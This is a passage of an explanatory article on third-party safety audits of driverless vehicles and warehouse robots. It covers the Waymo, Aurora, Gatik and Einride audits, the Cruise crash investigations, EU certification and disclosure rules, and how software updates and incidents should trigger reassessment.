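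Estimating an injury rate would be harder, because the tester would need to know how people move around robots and how often they make mistakes. Mcity could use police crash records and thousands of recorded cut-ins. Warehouse operators may have similar recordings, but an outside tester would have to persuade them to share.

Humanoids also have more conditions to vary. Mcity used 36 cases to cover a car cutting in, equivalent to six gaps combined with six speed differences. For a humanoid, a tester might add six points in its stride, six loads and six postures for the person nearby, which makes 7,776 combinations. Simulation could handle that number if it predicts falls accurately. The tester would still need to repeat some falls with a real robot, and might damage it each time.

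## What published audits of driverless vehicle companies covered

Several driverless vehicle companies have announced that outsiders audited them. Most of these audits examined how the company manages safety, and few examined how its vehicles drive. Readers can easily miss this from the headlines, which the companies usually write themselves.

### Waymo's processes and Waymo's crashes

TÜV SÜD has reviewed three Waymo programmes. In 2024 it checked the company's work with police, fire and ambulance crews against an AVSC guideline. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the cars could recognise an officer's instructions and handle an active accident scene. This part of the review covered the vehicle itself, but Waymo does not give the number of tests or report any failures.

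The other two audits, announced in November 2025, took several months. The first covered remote assistance, in which staff help a car when its software cannot interpret its surroundings with confidence. TÜV SÜD reviewed the training, watched the operation for several days, and found that it followed an AVSC best practice. The second covered the safety case programme. TÜV SÜD read the policies on how staff write claims, find evidence and manage the process, and interviewed employees to check that they applied them. Waymo reports that the programme follows all the guidance in the AVSC practice on assessing safety cases and meets ISO 15026-2.

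If TÜV SÜD did its work well, Waymo had a written process for building and checking its safety case, the process matched two published documents, and the employees interviewed were using it. A company with such a process is more likely to notice when a claim has no evidence or an update has made its cars worse.

TÜV SÜD audited the programme that produces the safety case, which doesn't establish that the claims in the case are true. Waymo doesn't report that the auditors judged the case itself, repeated a driving test or recalculated a crash rate. ISO 15026-2 sets no limit on crashes, so Waymo could have received the same audit result with the same policies and interviews even if its cars crashed more often than human drivers. The evidence that they crash less often comes from other sources, including the independent study of roughly 50 million miles and Waymo's published data, which covered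 22 million miles in 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides*.

Waymo overstates the result when it says the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", because the auditors spent only a few months on two programmes. Waymo (2025) describes the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to decide whether its driving system is ready for the road. An auditor would learn more about the cars by checking one software release against all twelve and finding out who approved any exceptions.

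### Audits of safety management

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, had TÜV SÜD audit its safety management system in 2024. The auditors reviewed how Aurora makes safety decisions, handles concerns and measures its own safety. They also interviewed staff, including the chief executive, who is formally accountable for safety. The auditors concluded that Aurora was proactive, responsible and thorough, according to Fleet News Daily's *Independent Audit Recognizes Aurora’s High Commitment to Self-Driving Safety* (2024).

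Outsiders can't check the adjectives in Aurora's announcement, because it lists no nonconformities and doesn't cover the requirements individually. The audit criteria came from AVSC00007, whose title refers to testing and evaluation, but Aurora presented the audit as part of its preparation for deploying driverless trucks at scale. The difference matters because a system that works for a few test trucks may not work for hundreds.

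Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving technology, chose to be audited against the safety management system (SMS) requirements in Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU. TÜV SÜD spent a year reviewing Mobileye's processes at several sites. Mobileye (2026) announced the result under a headline that TÜV SÜD "certifies" its safety approach, but reported in the text that in March 2026 TÜV SÜD issued a formal recommendation for an audit report. Even a certificate would have covered only Mobileye's management of safety, and a vehicle using its technology would still need approval.

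### Gatik's corrected announcement

Gatik made the most ambitious promise. In October 2024, Tech Brew reported, it committed to keeping drivers in its trucks until its safety case was complete and said the findings of the outside assessment would be public. The assessment was to use UL 4600 as its criterion, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Gatik enlists Edge Case Research and TÜV SÜD to assess safety case* (2024). Edge Case Research was helping with development, so only TÜV SÜD's part could count as a third-party audit.

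Gatik (2025) published the first results on 14 April 2025, then replaced the release with a corrected version. In the original, Gatik announced "independent, third-party validation" and said TÜV SÜD had found "substantial rigor and compliance". In the corrected version, it describes a "preliminary assessment" of its approach that serves as a "progress checkpoint" and opens a path to future compliance with standards. The new headline refers to a review instead of an audit, but a highlighted quotation from the chief executive still contains "independently-validated audit".

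The correction changes what a customer can conclude. A validated safety case would be a reason to let a truck drive with no one on board. A company can have a sound approach to writing a safety case and still find that the evidence doesn't show the truck is safe.

TÜV SÜD also measured Gatik's approach against its own internal framework. Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025) lists compliance with UL 4600 as one of six areas that the full assessment was meant to cover, and calls the progress so far "flawless". TÜV SÜD had reviewed two areas, the approaches to the safety case and to functional safety, but these don't match the six neatly, so it is hard to tell how much work remained. Of the promised findings, the progress report gives only the favourable outcome of two preliminary reviews, without test results, a list of gaps or a report from TÜV SÜD.

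### Einride and Motional

The Swedish company Einride builds electric trucks without a cab. RISE, a Swedish research institute, audited the safety case for its latest truck and software, along with many of the processes behind them. Einride commissioned the audit, but it presumably had less room to choose easy questions because the scope followed the Swedish transport regulator's requirements for trials and the regulator received the result.

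Einride's *Independently assessing the Safety Case for our Autonomous Trucks* says RISE reported satisfactory safety for the intended design and operational design domain. This is closer to a judgement on a vehicle than anything in the Aurora or Gatik announcements, but Einride doesn't specify the operating conditions or mention any driving tests by RISE. Einride discloses more than most companies by admitting that its processes need further development to meet the EU's approval rules.

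Einride also looks forward to planning with RISE how to get type approval. If RISE helps with the plan and later assesses the outcome, it will be judging its own advice.

Einride has also appointed TÜV SÜD to assess its SMS, including how it evaluates changes to its technology, EVMagz reports. The company announced the assessment ahead of a planned stock market listing, before there were any results.

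An earlier private audit also covered the vehicle. TÜV SÜD assessed Motional's driverless taxis for 18 months before endorsing test drives in Las Vegas with a "safety steward" in the passenger seat who could stop the car. The service Motional bought includes vehicle inspections and driving trials in real and simulated situations, according to TÜV SÜD's *AV Permit for Motional*. TÜV SÜD also advertises the service as practical help with design, which raises the same problem as RISE's planning work. The on-site audit of Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, likewise examined the machine's hazards, such as electric shock.

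Motional (2022) dates its endorsement to 2020 and calls it the first of its kind. Aurora, Gatik, Waymo and Einride have since described their own audits as firsts. Each audit covered something different or used different criteria, so all of these claims may be right, but a buyer can't use the results to rank the companies.

### For and against auditing processes

The main argument for process audits is that a company's procedure for approving updates may last for years, whereas any update can make a driving test out of date. An auditor can also examine that procedure before a fleet has driven the millions of miles needed to estimate a crash rate. Some dangers also lie outside the vehicle, such as a remote worker's lack of emergency training.

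Koopman doubts that such reviews are always as independent as they look. In *Independence and Safety*, he counts a review as independent only if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular result. He warns that reviewers who know system safety but little about machine learning may miss gaps in an expert's argument. None of the company announcements describes the audit team's experience with machine learning.

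Koopman also asks what happens if the assessment is negative. Gatik had made its launch depend on the outcome, and Einride's result went to a regulator. Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless vehicles when TÜV SÜD audited its safety case programme, and Waymo doesn't explain what a negative result would have changed.

Richard Goebelt of the TÜV association, which represents auditors, argues that authorities can't see the actual risk without real-time data and information about software changes, according to eMove360. The association's members would profit from the outside testing he recommends, but his point is sound, and it also applies to an auditor who only reads policies and interviews staff.

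Critics can also point to Cruise, which had a safety management system (SMS) and a safety review board of outside experts, according to The Robot Report. Neither was a third-party audit, but TÜV SÜD praised Aurora for similar arrangements. Koopman suggests asking whether an advisory board can veto a release, since managers can ignore a board that lacks that power.

### Two investigations of the Cruise crash

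California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash of 2 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what its staff had told regulators, and Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Cruise filed both reports with the state's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

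Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and documents. It collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It didn't interview the regulators, and some witnesses were unavailable, partly because Cruise had laid off 24% of its staff. Exponent inspected the car, reviewed its recordings frame by frame, met the engineers, and read maintenance records and Cruise's own analysis. It couldn't guarantee that Cruise's data were complete and didn't have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

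#### What the car did

Exponent found that the pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. The car was then 6.55 metres away and travelling at 18.4 mph, so it could have avoided her only by starting to brake at that moment. It began braking 0.25 seconds before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but didn't calculate how much less severe the impact would have been if the car had braked earlier.

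The car then set off again and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph, which a human driver would not have done. Its laser scanners had detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the car. The software responded to side impacts by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. The software never detected that a person was under the car, which stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others and the software treated this as a fault.

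Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure that could have contributed to the dragging, which was therefore mainly the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses.

#### What Cruise told regulators

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At the meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video and waited for questions instead of mentioning the dragging. In three meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing crash reports to NHTSA, with little supervision from Cruise's lawyers, and the first two reports omitted the dragging.

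Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The conclusion and the admission can be narrowly reconciled, because Cruise had summarised the law firm's conclusion as applying to the oral briefings, while the criminal charge concerned a written report. But Quinn Emanuel's own wording was broader, and anyone who relied on it would have thought Cruise's conduct less serious than Cruise later admitted.

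In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors, Cruise's owner, and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about the carmaker's part in events. The report does mention that General Motors urged Cruise to disclose the dragging in the third report to NHTSA. Smith also criticises the heavy redaction of Exponent's analysis, which hides even the number of cameras on the car.

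The table compares these investigations with the earlier audits. For the audits, the access and results are those that the companies reported.

| Review | Object | Criteria | Access | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo first responder programme, TÜV SÜD, 2024 | Programme and some vehicle behaviour | AVSC guideline | Included closed-course tests | Consistent with the guideline | Company statement |
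| Waymo safety case programme, TÜV SÜD, 2025 | Process | AVSC practice, ISO 15026-2 | Policies, interviews | Conforms | Company statement |
| Waymo remote assistance, TÜV SÜD, 2025 | Process and daily operation | AVSC practice | Training, site visit | Conforms | Company statement |
| Aurora, TÜV SÜD, 2024 | SMS | AVSC00007 | Policies, interviews | Favourable | Company statement |
| Gatik, TÜV SÜD, 2025 | Approach to safety case and functional safety | TÜV SÜD's internal framework | Functional safety files | Approach aligned, preliminary | Company statements |
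| Einride, RISE | Safety case and processes | Swedish trial rules, industry standards | Evidence from Einride | Satisfactory for one design and domain | Company statement |
| Mobileye, TÜV SÜD, 2026 | SMS | Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Policies and processes at several sites | Recommended | Company statement |
| Cruise, Quinn Emanuel, 2024 | Disclosure after one crash | Regulators' allegations | 205,000 documents, 88 interviews | Serious failures, intent not established | Full report |
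| Cruise, Exponent, 2023 | One car in one crash | None, as it sought causes | Car, recordings, engineers | Wrong impact location led to the dragging | Redacted report |

### What an earlier review could have found

A good process audit might have found Cruise's reporting problems before the crash. Cruise had a playbook for responding to incidents, but staff abandoned it that night because it took too much manual work, according to Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report. An auditor who only read the playbook would probably have approved it, but staging a mock crash could have shown that staff would give up on it. A drill could also have revealed the delay in sharing the full video, which was ready at 2:14 a.m. but wasn't posted internally until 6:28 because staff were waiting for the rest of the car's data to download.

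The fault in the car would have been much harder to find. Interviews about policy would probably not have uncovered a mislabelled lane or a wrong guess about where a person was. Crash statistics wouldn't have helped either, since Luu's summary describes this as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. A track test with a dummy partly under the bumper might have exposed the fault, if somebody had thought to run one. A careful reader of the safety case could also have asked how the car makes sure nobody is underneath before it moves again.

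Investigators know where to look after a crash, but they may not examine anything else. Exponent explained a few seconds of driving in great detail, but both reports exclude Cruise's wider safety processes, and neither establishes whether its other cars were safe. In November 2023, Cruise announced plans to extend Exponent's work to all its safety systems and to hire another expert to assess its safety culture.

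An auditor could use the investigators' method without waiting for a serious injury. The company would hand over its list of minor crashes and near misses, and the auditor would pick five. For each, the auditor would get the vehicle's recordings, the staff's messages, the software changes that followed and the report to the regulator. With a small fraction of the access Quinn Emanuel and Exponent had, the auditor would test the car and the company's processes on the same events.

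## How findings reach operators, regulators and the public

An auditor who finds a fault in a robot normally tells the manufacturer first. How quickly the manufacturer has to act depends on how the auditor grades the finding. Most grades come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for firms that certify management systems.

A major nonconformity is an unmet requirement that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Under the definition in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Major nonconformity*, auditors can also use this grade when they seriously doubt that products will meet requirements, or when several minor nonconformities on the same subject suggest a systemic failure. A minor nonconformity, such as one missing signature in sixty otherwise complete records, does not affect the system's ability to achieve its intended results.

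An observation is a warning about something that could later become a nonconformity. The standard mentions only "opportunities for improvement", which the client may ignore. *Findings classification* (2020), from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, accepts both labels if auditors can clearly tell them apart. But the auditor must first decide whether the client has broken a requirement. If so, the standard forbids recording the finding as an opportunity for improvement, which an auditor might be tempted to do because the client is paying.

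The client responds to a nonconformity with a correction, which fixes the fault, and a corrective action, which removes its cause. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify both before certifying the client. If it is minor, the certifier only has to accept the client's plan, so a newly certified company may still have faults it has promised to fix. Schellman, an American certifier, wants a completed report within 14 days, whether the nonconformity is major or minor.

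### A robot that slides on a wet floor

Suppose a warehouse robot's handbook gives a stopping distance of 0.75 metres from a speed of 1.5 metres per second, on dry or wet concrete. The auditor measures 0.75 metres on a dry floor. On a wet floor, the robot slows at 1.25 metres per second squared and needs 1.2 metres to stop, including the 0.3 metres it travels before braking starts. Its scanner detects people 1 metre away, so it would hit someone standing there at about 0.7 metres per second.

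A notified body can't certify a robot that fails a legal safety requirement, so it doesn't need to grade such a finding. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires safe braking in all ground conditions the maker allows for. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires the truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021).

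An auditor of the maker's management system also has to find out why the handbook was wrong. Suppose engineers copied the wet-floor figure from an older model with softer tyres. The auditor has good grounds to call this a major nonconformity, since robots already on sale don't meet a safety requirement, though the maker may argue that one untested figure is minor. The grades describe the management system rather than the danger, and an auditor who only counted missing test records could easily call this minor.

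As a correction, the maker informs every warehouse and limits the robot to 1 metre per second wherever the floor may be wet, which shortens its stopping distance on wet floors to 0.6 metres. As a corrective action, it stops staff from publishing any stopping distance without a test record for that model and floor. The maker could not solve the problem more cheaply by deleting the word "wet" from the handbook, because EU law also covers conditions that it can reasonably foresee, such as a freshly mopped warehouse floor.

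Before closing the finding, the auditor repeats the wet test, checks that delivered robots have the new limit, and looks up a few recent handbook figures to see whether staff follow the new procedure. Some certifiers may require less. A submission to European Accreditation describes a certifier that certified a client before the client had shown that it had dealt with a nonconformity.

### What the operator receives

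The warehouse operator usually sees none of this correspondence. Under the Machinery Regulation, it receives the maker's declaration of conformity and the instructions. The instructions must describe the intended use, known misuses, the precautions the user must take and the risks that remain despite the maker's safety measures. Sales brochures must not contradict the instructions on safety.

If a notified body examined the robot's design, it sends the maker a certificate that lists any conditions. The Commission, national authorities and other notified bodies can request a copy. A warehouse buying the robot has no such right, so it should ask for a copy in the purchase contract. The notified body can't give the warehouse its evaluation report unless the maker agrees.

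The certificate may leave out the software version, because the regulation only requires a type number. The robot must be able to show which safety software it is running, so a buyer who gets the certified version number in writing can compare it with the version on the robot.

A warehouse manager can read all these documents and still use the robot somewhere unsafe. Suppose the manager reads that the robot complies with ISO 3691-4, that its braking control reaches performance level d, and that the speed limit on wet floors is 1 metre per second. The manager sends it at that speed into a freezer with a film of ice near the door. The braking control works correctly, but the wheels slide. The robot slows at 0.5 metres per second squared, needs 1.2 metres to stop and hits a worker standing 1 metre away.

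Performance level d describes how rarely the braking control fails and doesn't measure tyre grip. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition, excludes the additional hazards of freezers. TÜV Rheinland gives 5 °C as the lowest normal indoor temperature under the previous edition. TÜV Rheinland also notes that the standard doesn't cover people who step sideways into the truck's path, though workers in a busy aisle probably do this every day.

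American standards have useful names for the two places that the manager confused. ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2020) covers the design of robots that are acceptably safe in a "specified operating environment", which the maker documents. A part for users, which the robotics trade association A3 (2026) published in April, covers changes in the "current operating environment", where the robot actually works. An operator has to compare the two environments, and for the freezer, an hour with a tape measure and a cardboard box would have been enough. EU workplace law likewise requires employers to assess the risks at their own sites.

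### What regulators receive

A notified body must report four kinds of decision to its notifying authority, the national office that supervises it. The table shows how each kind would apply to the robot with the wet-floor problem, assuming the law requires the robot to have a certificate.

| Decision | What it could mean for the robot | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | It never gets a certificate | The maker can't start selling it |
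| Restricted | The certificate covers only robots with the 1 metre per second limit | Sales continue within that limit |
| Suspended | The certificate is invalid until the maker fixes the braking | Sales pause |
| Withdrawn | The notified body cancels the certificate | The maker must stop selling it |

The regulation generally requires the certification body to report all refusals, suspensions and restrictions of certificates, but it sets no deadline in days. Its detailed procedure for design certificates lets the body list them periodically or on request instead. A suspended certificate can become valid again, which ISO (2020) calls restoration.

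None of these decisions removes robots already in use. The maker has to fix or recall them. When the market surveillance authority finds that a robot doesn't comply with the rules, it gives the maker a reasonable period to correct the problem and informs the notified body. If the maker does nothing or the risk persists, the authority must restrict sales or have the robot withdrawn or recalled, and make sure the public is told. The announcement must identify the robot, explain the risk and include the maker's arguments.

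A maker that fixes a fault promptly can avoid a public announcement. This gives makers a good reason to act fast, but a warehouse that overlooked the maker's email may never learn that its robots need a lower speed limit.

Authorities can also check which safety software a robot was running. The robot must be able to log each version and keep the entry for five years after the upload. If a robot injures someone in 2029, the authority can find out which version was installed. The regulation reserves the log for authorities, so an insurer can't use the regulation to demand a copy.

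Regulators of driverless vehicles get information more regularly. The European Union's rules for automated driving systems require makers to report specified data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities. In the United States, the proposed AV STEP program would have given NHTSA a summary report from an assessor.

### Should the public see the full report?

The public usually learns of an audit from an entry in a certifier's database, which gives the company's name and location, the standard, the scope and whether the certificate is valid. Otherwise it learns from an announcement by the audited company, as with Waymo and Gatik. Neither source normally lists nonconformities.

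The best argument for publishing full reports is that people who share an aisle or a street with a robot bear the risk but have no contract, so they can't demand the report as a large customer can. Publication would also help other makers, since those using the same tyres, for example, would want to know about a problem on wet floors. Auditors would probably take more care if outside engineers could check their work.

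The usual objection to publishing audit findings is confidentiality, which is sometimes legitimate. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders often need expert help to interpret the details. For example, a newspaper might rank companies by their number of nonconformities, which would penalize those that hired the strictest auditors.

Companies can also argue that publicity makes audits less honest, because engineers who expect to be quoted will say less, lawyers will sit in on interviews, and managers may choose a narrower scope. This is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it on robot audits. But it applies mostly to what people tell the auditor. Publicity doesn't change physical measurements, such as the distance a robot needs to stop on a wet floor.

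Aviation crash investigators generally publish their final reports, while international rules restrict disclosure of witness statements and cockpit recordings. Robot auditors could likewise publish their measurements and conclusions and keep interview notes private.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators get the full audit report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Reports would follow a standard structure, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Who writes the summary matters a great deal, as Gatik's first announcement showed. The auditor should write it, and a regulator that has both versions should check that they agree.

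A summary for the warehouse robot could be as short as this:

> We tested software version 6.1 on dry and wet concrete. On wet concrete the robot needed 1.2 metres to stop instead of the documented 0.75, a major nonconformity. The maker reduced the speed limit on wet floors to 1 metre per second. We repeated the test and closed the finding. We did not test on ice. These results lapse when the braking or detection software changes.

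This reveals no trade secrets, and it would have warned the manager with the freezer. EU law may allow even more disclosure. The Machinery Regulation protects trade secrets "unless disclosure is in the public interest", though it doesn't specify who decides what qualifies.

Regulators could limit how long audit findings stay secret. The American board that oversees financial auditors keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, then publishes any the firm hasn't dealt with. That delay would suit a fault in a robot maker's record-keeping, but not a braking fault, because people working next to the robot need to know about it sooner.

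### How long a finding stays valid

To renew a five-year design certificate under the Machinery Regulation, the maker applies 6 to 12 months before the certificate expires. If the maker confirms that neither the robot nor the state of the art has changed, and the notified body agrees, the body renews the certificate without new tests. One set of tests could therefore support ten years of sales. This is reasonable if the machine hasn't changed, but the body relies heavily on the maker to report any changes.

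Certificates issued under the old machinery directive remain valid until they expire, according to the Czech standards office ÚNMZ. A buyer in 2028 may therefore receive a certificate that predates the new rules on safety software, and should check which law it refers to.

Certifiers of management systems make yearly surveillance visits to check whether a company still follows its procedures. A maker can update every robot in a fleet overnight, so these visits are too infrequent to catch a bad update in time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. They also suggest reviewing slow-changing things such as safety culture periodically, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

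EU law relies more on the maker's judgement. The rule on substantial modifications applies mainly to customers who alter their robots. The maker is the first to decide whether its own update may affect conformity and therefore needs the notified body's approval.

### Three updates to one fleet

Suppose a notified body has certified the design of 200 warehouse robots. They use a neural network to detect people 1 metre away and stop within 0.75 metres on dry concrete. The maker then releases three updates.

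The first update gives the robots a new route planner with 40,000 lines of new code. The maker can show that the planner can't change the speed limits, the brakes or the person detector, so the robots don't need reassessment. But if the planner starts sending them through a loading bay where rain blows in, the warehouse has to reassess its own site.

The second changes only the braking deceleration, reducing it from 2.5 to 1.8 metres per second squared so that boxes don't topple. The robots now need about 0.93 metres to stop. They still stop before reaching a person, but with only 7 centimetres to spare, and the documented stopping distance is now wrong. The notified body should repeat the stopping tests and approve a new figure, but it doesn't need to redo the rest of the assessment.

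The third update retrains the neural network so the robots stop less often for shadows and hanging plastic. The program code doesn't change, but a detector that ignores more shadows may also ignore more people, and the old test results are for a network the robots no longer use. This update needs the most thorough reassessment, with new test results for people standing, crouching and partly hidden, and new trials with dummies.

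The amount of new code is a poor guide to whether a release should be reported. The size of each change in behaviour is also a poor guide, because small changes add up. If each release adds 2 centimetres to a robot's stopping distance, the maker may consider every change too small to report, yet after ten releases the distance will have grown from 0.75 to 0.95 metres. The maker should therefore compare each release with the version the auditor examined, as well as with the previous release.

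Vehicle regulators haven't settled this question either. In May 2026, the UN working group on automated driving still listed system updates and their thresholds among its topics for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### When an incident should reopen an audit

An incident should reopen an audit when it contradicts something the auditor concluded, and one incident can be enough. If the audit found that the robot stops before touching a stationary person, and the robot then hits one on a dry floor, either the finding was wrong or something has changed since.

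Other findings are about how often something happens, so the auditor needs a threshold for acting on them. Suppose the audit accepted that one stop in 1,000 may exceed the documented distance. In a month with 4,000 stops, the fleet should average four stops that are too long. Chance alone would produce six or more in about one month in five, so six would be unremarkable. Chance would produce twelve or more only about once in 1,000 months, so at twelve the auditor should re-examine the fleet. The maker and auditor should agree on the threshold beforehand, because after a bad month the maker will want to call it normal.

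The UN working group has been discussing similar questions for driverless vehicles. A proposal from the engineering society SAE would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. Another SAE proposal would require makers to find the root cause of any collision involving the driving system during its tests, while collisions after deployment would come under in-service monitoring. Vehicle makers and suppliers have warned that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for storing months of data from heavy vehicles. If every hard stop triggers storage, investigators may struggle to find the dangerous ones.

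Robot auditors get much less information. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a register of complaints only "if necessary", and doesn't require them to send it to the notified body. EU countries give the Commission accident data every five years, which it can use to decide whether a category of machine needs compulsory outside assessment. This may eventually help with future robots, but it is too slow to protect people working with today's robots.

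Accredited certifiers of workplace safety systems already require their clients to report serious accidents without delay, and can then carry out a special audit. A robot certifier could write the same requirement into its contracts and extend it to near misses, since a robot may have many of these before it hits someone.

Suppose that a year after the auditor closed the wet-floor finding, a warehouse reports that a robot slid into a pallet at the permitted 1 metre per second. The logs show normal braking commands and the certified software. But the tyres are worn, and on wet concrete they slow the robot at only 0.6 metres per second squared. It now needs 1.03 metres to stop, slightly more than the distance at which it detects people. The auditor had tested it on new tyres. Before the auditor can close the finding again, the maker has to set a wear limit, pass the wet test with tyres worn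 to that limit, and tell every warehouse when to replace them.
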